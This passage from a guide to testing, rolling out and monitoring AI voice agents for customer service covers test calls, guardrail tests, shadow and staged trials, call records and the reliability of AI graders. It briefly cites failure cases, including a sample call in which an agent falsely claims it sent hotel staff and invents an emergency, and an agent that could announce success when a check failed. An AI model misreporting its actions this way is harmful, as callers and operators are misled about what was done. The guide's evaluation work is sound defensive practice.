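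Spain has gone further. Its customer service act of December 2025 bars large companies and providers of basic services, such as energy, water and telecoms, from relying only on automated systems. It also entitles their customers to speak to a person if they ask. The act gave these companies until late December 2026 to adapt.

The act also sets a standard of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. In the earlier staffing example, 77% of transferred callers would reach a person within three minutes with 14 employees on duty, and 90% would with 15. Meeting the 95% standard would take 16.

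## Testing before launch and reviewing calls afterwards

An operator can set a rule that every caller who asks for a person gets one. To check that the agent follows it, someone has to call the agent before launch, ask for a person in many different ways and see whether they reach one. The agent's bookings, refunds and recorded notices also need testing before launch. Real callers will still do things that nobody thought to test, so the operator has to keep reviewing calls afterwards.

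### Writing the test calls

The operator can start writing test calls from the list of call types it used to decide what to automate. OpenAI recommends beginning with 10 to 50 test calls for the tasks that the agent must get right. Each test call needs to specify the caller's goal, the records before the call, the records that should exist afterwards, and anything the agent must not do.

In an example from OpenAI's guide to testing GPT-Live, a caller asks for a table on August 7 and immediately corrects the date to August 6. To pass, the agent must create exactly one reservation, for the 6th, and confirm it only after the booking system accepts it.

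The tests should also include calls in which the agent should not take the action being tested. For example, an operator that tests whether the agent gives refunds should also test whether it refuses requests that don't qualify. OpenAI describes a team whose agent scored 98% on transferring callers who needed a person, but then transferred almost everybody in an internal trial. The team's tests had included hardly any calls that the agent should have handled itself.

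### Making the calls harder

OpenAI suggests three stages of testing:

1. A synthetic voice makes a single request. A failure here probably comes from the instructions or the tools, because the sound is clean.
2. A recording of a real person makes the same request, with and without noise.
3. A second AI model plays the caller through a whole conversation, pursuing a goal that the agent can't see.

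Tests of interruptions belong in the third stage, since a recording can't react to what the agent says. Other companies offer similar tools. Google's *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* describes a simulated caller that speaks its turns aloud, and Microsoft provides AI graders for agents built on its Voice Live service.

OpenAI's software can add noise, background speech, echo, gaps in the audio or the narrow sound of a phone line to a recording. The operator should test these one at a time to find the cause of a failure, then together. In *EVA-Bench*, a French accent and coffee-shop noise each lowered the task completion of cascades by 10 percentage points on average, and together they lowered it by 19 points. Speech-to-speech models lost less than 5 points on average with both.

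Each test call also needs several runs. EVA-Bench ran every scenario five times, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the accuracy standard at least once in 71% of scenarios. Its estimated chance of meeting the standard five times in a row was 28%.

Running 30 test scenarios five times each takes 150 calls. Repeating the ten riskiest five times under each of six difficult sound conditions adds 300. If each call lasts four minutes and GPT-Live plays both the agent and the caller, the voice charges for all 450 calls come to $180.

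Some failures will be caused by the test rather than the agent. EVA-Bench reran 12% of its simulated calls in a check of four systems, nearly always because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions. In OpenAI's sample call, the scoring software counted one goodbye as two turns, so the agent was scored as answering only 75% of the caller's turns. An operator should listen to a failed call before changing the agent.

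### Testing the interventions

Guardrails and stop controls need tests of their own, because they may never run during an ordinary test call. OpenAI lists several situations to try, including these:

| Situation | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Slow check | Delay the check's answer by ten seconds | The action stays blocked |
| Failed check | Make the check return nonsense | The action stays blocked, and the agent doesn't announce success |
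| False alarm | Flag a harmless request on purpose | The caller can still finish the task |
| Alarm while the agent is speaking | Trigger it halfway through a sentence | The agent stops, and no old audio plays later |
| Alarm while an action is running | Trigger it after the request leaves the server | The software cancels the action or finds out whether it happened |
| Late result | Return a cancelled lookup after 20 seconds | The agent doesn't use it |

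The tester should separately check the action, the records, the agent's words and the sound at the caller's end, because an agent may apologise correctly for a refund that still goes through. The operator should also use the stop controls during a test call.

### Replaying a call from one saved point

To find out whether a more expensive background model handles changes to orders better, the operator can test it and the cheaper model on forks of the same saved GPT-Live session. Starting a new conversation for each test may give one model an easier caller.

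OpenAI illustrates the method with the example of a caller who wants an order sent to her office. The operator records the conversation until the caller has identified the order, then ends the session. Every trial starts from that recording and uses the same audio of her next request. The operator has to restore the test order before each trial, or the second trial will begin with the address already changed.

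With 50 saved calls, the operator can run both models on each call and compare the results call by call. Suppose the expensive model succeeds on eight calls where the cheaper one fails, and the cheaper one succeeds on two where the expensive one fails. On the other 40 calls, both succeed or both fail, so those calls don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time, so the operator needs more calls before paying for the expensive one.

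Forks keep the original voice model and starting instructions, so this method can't compare two voice models. To compare them, the operator has to start new sessions and supply the earlier conversation as text, which loses the sound of the caller's voice. Only the first reply after the saved point allows a strictly fair comparison, because a simulated caller may respond differently to each version after that.

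### How many test calls are enough

An agent that completes 300 test calls without a serious failure may still fail one caller in 100. If the true rate of serious failures is p, the chance that n independent calls all avoid one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 clean calls is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). A clean test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The line in the earlier staffing example, which receives 600 calls an hour, would have six serious failures an hour at a 1% rate.

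| Serious failures found | Calls needed to rule out a 1% rate | Calls needed to rule out a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Three thousand simulated four-minute calls would cost about $1,200 in GPT-Live charges. The main obstacles are making the calls independent and similar to real ones, and recognising every serious failure.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent. In EVA-Bench, differences between scenarios explained up to 47% of the variation in some scores. If r is that share and m is the number of runs per scenario, n calls are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent calls. For example, if r is 0.47, running 60 scenarios five times each is equivalent to about 104 independent calls, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 3%.

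An operator needs deliberately difficult test calls, like OpenAI's synthetic safety prompts, to find faults. These calls can't show how often callers will encounter those faults, so the operator also needs a separate set that mixes easy and difficult calls in realistic proportions.

Rerunning the same 300 calls after fixing a fault doesn't restore the guarantee, because the operator has adjusted the agent to those calls. OpenAI recommends setting some tests aside and using them only occasionally. If scores rise on the familiar tests but not on the reserved ones, the agent hasn't become better at handling calls in general.

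### The silent test

An operator can test a new agent on real calls before any caller hears it speak, which can expose faults that simulated calls miss. Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-Live in ChatGPT. The company sent a small but growing share of voice sessions to both its existing system and the new one. Users heard only the existing system, while the new one ran in read-only mode.

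A supporting component reached its limit sooner than OpenAI's load tests had predicted, so requests piled up and delays grew. OpenAI switched from asking how many requests each graphics processor could handle to asking how many conversations the whole system could sustain with all audio on time. Sending sessions to distant data centres also added delay at several points, so the company began checking each release together with each region's available capacity.

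Other faults took time to develop, and short load tests had rarely produced them. Long sessions used up memory, reconnections strained the software that restores a conversation, and ordinary hang-ups revealed errors in how sessions closed.

The monitoring had faults too. Some dashboards showed averages that hid individual failing machines, and some deployed systems had different settings from the ones OpenAI had tested. The company added more detailed measurements, compared settings with those of a version known to work, and built controls to switch off parts of the system quickly.

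An operator whose calls pass through its own audio bridge can run a similar test by copying the caller's audio to the new agent and discarding its replies. The operator should connect the new agent to mock tools, because otherwise both agents might book the same table. The operator pays for two agents on every call, and its notice to callers has to cover any additional company that receives the audio.

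A silent test reveals little about how the new agent would handle a conversation. If the existing agent asks for an order number when the new one would have asked for a postcode, the caller gives the order number, and from then on the new agent hears answers to questions it didn't ask. The operator also cannot learn whether callers would have understood the new agent, interrupted it or hung up.

### Small live trials

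The next step is to let the new agent answer a few real calls. If the line with 600 calls an hour is open 12 hours a day, it receives 7,200 calls a day.

| Share sent to the new agent | Calls a day | Calls before the next stage | Time needed | Failure rate ruled out if there are no serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 300 | 4 to 5 days | Above 1% |
| 10% | 720 | 3,000 | 4 to 5 days | Above 0.1% |
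| 50% | 3,600 | 30,000 | 8 to 9 days | Above 0.01% |

The last column is accurate only if the operator would notice every serious failure. Listening to 300 four-minute calls takes 20 hours, but listening to 3,000 takes 200 hours, so from the second stage onwards the operator has to rely partly on automatic checks of its records.

The software should choose callers for the new agent at random, because an agent that took only the quiet morning calls would look better than it is. Callers who ring back should get the same agent they had before. The first stage should also run when enough staff are on duty to take over calls.

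Before the trial starts, the operator should write down the conditions for returning to the old agent, while nobody yet has a reason to defend the new one. A single missed emergency, payment taken without consent or disclosure of another customer's details is enough to send all new calls to the old agent.

A drop takes more calls to detect when the completion rate is lower. If the old agent completes 80% of its calls, an equally good new one would complete about 58 of its first 72. Completing only 54 would be a drop of five percentage points, but it could easily be chance. To detect a true five-point drop reliably, the operator needs about 1,100 calls on each agent, which the new one would receive in a day and a half at the second stage.

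The operator can switch back to the old agent only if it still runs. They should keep its instructions, tools and settings unchanged until the new agent has handled every call for a few weeks.

### The record of each call

To explain a failure later, a reviewer needs to reconstruct what the caller said, what the agent did and what the caller heard.

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
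| Audio, with each speaker on a separate channel | What each person said, and who talked over whom |
| Transcript, including later corrections | What the checks and graders read |
| Log of the speech that played | Which words could have reached the caller |
| Tool calls, their results and the final records | What the agent changed |
| Versions of the models, instructions, tools and settings | Whether the fault began with an update |
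| Alerts, failed checks and staff interventions | Whether the safeguards worked |
| Reason the call ended, and any repeat call within a week | Whether the caller probably got what they needed |

All of these records need the same call number and timestamps from the same clock. Otherwise a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the caller said "stop" before or after the refund went through. The operator can delete the audio earlier than the other records, and retention rules may require this.

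Because the transcript may not match what the model heard, OpenAI advises operators to listen to roughly 1% to 5% of sessions from start to finish. At 1%, the example line would need about five hours of listening a day.

### Choosing which calls to review

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Estimates how often common problems occur | Most rare failures |
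| Sampling by risk | Finds serious failures with less listening | Problems that set off none of the chosen signals |
| Automated grading | Covers every call cheaply | Errors that the grader can't recognise |

Useful signs of risk include a payment, a failed tool call, a guardrail alert, a long silence and a caller who rings back. OpenAI also suggests reviewing more calls when delays, tool errors or transfers are more common than usual.

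An operator that mainly reviews risky calls also needs to sample other calls at random, and it must keep the two sets of results separate. Suppose 500 of 10,000 calls show a sign of risk. Reviewers listen to 100 of these and find 20 with errors, then listen to 200 of the other 9,500 and find two. These samples suggest about 100 errors among the risky calls and about 95 among the rest, so the overall error rate is probably close to 2%. Combining the samples without adjusting for group size would give 22 errors in 300 calls, or 7%.

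The second estimate is very uncertain, because two errors in 200 calls are compatible with anything from about a dozen to 340 errors among the 9,500. Even so, roughly half of the errors may be in calls that showed no sign of risk, and the operator could not have learned this by reviewing only the risky calls.

### How well automated graders agree with people

Automated grading is attractive because careful human review is slow. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that their reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes to review each conversation and trace every error. At that rate, reviewing 300 calls would take 120 to 180 hours.

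AI graders can do well when the question is narrow and its definition has been carefully tested. EVA-Bench compared its AI graders with human linguists on four qualities, including whether the agent stuck to the facts and whether it was brief enough. Agreement between the graders and the linguists ranged from 0.78 to 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two linguists ranged from 0.74 to 0.83.

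Singh and colleagues, of the customer service software company Sprinklr, had people, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 score 242 voice agent conversations, and found much less agreement on safety. On whether agents for a telecoms company took more turns than necessary, the three gave similar scores of 0.88, 0.96 and 0.99. On whether those agents obtained explicit confirmation before irreversible actions, people gave 0.99, GPT-4.1 gave 0.20 and GPT-5 gave 0.19.

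The paper's appendix defines the safety score as the share of irreversible actions that the agent took only after confirmation. By that definition, people thought nearly every action had been confirmed, while the graders thought four in five had not. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that people were stricter about safety and recorded more safety events. An operator with such a result should listen to a few of the disputed calls before trusting either set of scores.

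Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In one set of telecoms conversations, three reviewers' average counts of the turns the agent took to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. The operator should first have two people score the same calls, and rewrite the definition of what they are counting if their answers differ this much.

Those graders read transcripts, but *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that listen to the recording. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with those of three people on 209 recordings from a Salesforce customer service agent, 57 of which had faults added on purpose. For six of the eight qualities scored, the model was within one point of the human average on a five-point scale in 60% to 92% of the recordings.

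This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people gave most of the recordings high scores. Their average score for the agent's handling of accents was 4.88, so a program that gave every call a 5 would also agree with them most of the time. When Sayyad and colleagues distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest parts of the sound, people lowered their clarity scores for all eight, but the model didn't lower any of its scores. A simple program that detects this kind of distortion would do better.

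A newer grader can also change the scores when the agent hasn't changed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, clarity scores fell to 1.5 points below the human average, and the share of scores within one point of that average dropped from 89% to 35%. An operator that didn't know the grader had changed might think its agent had got worse. Operators should keep a set of calls that people have already scored and test any new grader on them before using it.

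The savings are large enough to justify this work. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that three people would need about 35 hours to score 100 five-minute sessions, while the model could do it for a few dollars. They propose that people still check 10% of the sessions.

Some of those checks should cover calls that passed. In a sample call from LiveKit's *Benchmarks*, a hotel guest with an upset stomach asks for medical advice. The agent says it has sent staff to the room and tells the guest to hang up and dial 911. LiveKit's test marks the call as passed, perhaps because the agent correctly refused to give medical advice. A hotel manager would want to know about the false emergency and whether the agent really sent anyone.

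Ordinary code can answer that second question from the hotel's records. Negi and colleagues warn against using an AI grader in place of such a check without disclosing it. The operator should use ordinary code wherever records can answer the question, and reserve AI graders for questions such as whether an explanation was clear.

### Comparing groups of callers

Average accuracy can hide accent problems like those in τ-voice from the operator. Balic and Hijazi's *Why reliable voice AI starts with continuous testing* gives the example of an agent that is 95% accurate overall but 70% accurate for non-native speakers. If those speakers make 10% of the calls, accuracy for everyone else is about 98%.

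If a group makes up about a tenth of calls, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 from that group, which gives a margin of error of 16 percentage points. With 100 calls from the group, the margin falls to nine points. The operator should therefore review a fixed number of calls from each group and weight the results by each group's share of all calls when calculating the overall rate.

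The operator first has to know which group each caller belongs to. The system usually records the language of a call, but not the caller's accent or whether they have a speech impairment. Software that guesses these from the voice will make mistakes and create sensitive data about people who never agreed to it. The operator can ask callers for the information in a voluntary survey, and pay people with different accents and speech impairments to make test calls.

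If all testers make the same ten calls, the operator can compare the groups directly. Twenty people per group would produce 200 calls from each group, but someone the agent misunderstands once will probably have trouble again, so adding people helps more than adding calls per person. The testers should include people who stammer, speak slowly or have slurred speech, because each may run into a different fault, such as the agent cutting off someone who stammers or mishearing someone with slurred speech.

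Public recordings can supplement these tests. Negi and colleagues mention HEAR, a collection of 87,000 recordings from 843 people that researchers built to look for bias in AI models that process audio. An operator still needs to test with its own callers' names, streets and products, which such a collection won't contain.

For real calls, the operator should compare groups of callers on the same type of request, since one group may ring more often about difficult problems. Besides completed tasks, it should count how often callers had to repeat themselves, how often the agent cut them off, and how many hung up or needed a transfer. Otherwise, callers who give up in the first minute may be missing from the figures.

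Automated graders are a poor tool for this comparison. If speech recognition makes more errors with one accent, a grader that reads the transcript may mark the agent down for mistakes it didn't make. The audio grader that Sayyad and colleagues tested gave accent-handling scores that barely correlated with people's scores. The operator should rely on its booking or order records instead.

### Turning an incident into a test

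Suppose a diner arrives on August 6 and the restaurant has her down for August 7. A reviewer can follow her request through the record of the call to find where the date changed:

- If the recording is clear but the transcript is wrong, the reviewer should check which of the two the agent acted on.
- If the transcript contains "August 6" but the tool call contains August 7, the fault lies in the delegation.
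- If the tool call was right but the booking is wrong, the booking system or its connection is at fault.
- If the booking is right, the agent may have told her the wrong date, or she may have missed the correction.

The operator then writes the shortest test call that reproduces the fault. It should run the test on the unchanged agent first, because a test that the faulty agent passes can't show that a repair worked. If the fault appears in only one run out of five, five clean runs after the repair are weak evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired agent would also produce five clean runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Requiring fourteen clean runs would reduce that chance to about 4%.

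The original recording contains the diner's voice and perhaps her phone number, so the operator should have someone else record the request with invented details. The operator should also add similar calls, such as one in which the caller corrects the time or party size, and one in which the caller mentions two dates but corrects neither. Without that last call, the operator might not notice a fix that makes the agent always book the second date it hears.

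The operator adds the new test to a set that it runs after every change to the instructions, tools or models. Balic and Hijazi recommend also running these tests after changes to the phone system, and recording near misses as well as failures. A wrong date that the diner noticed during the read-back did no harm, but the next caller may miss the same error.
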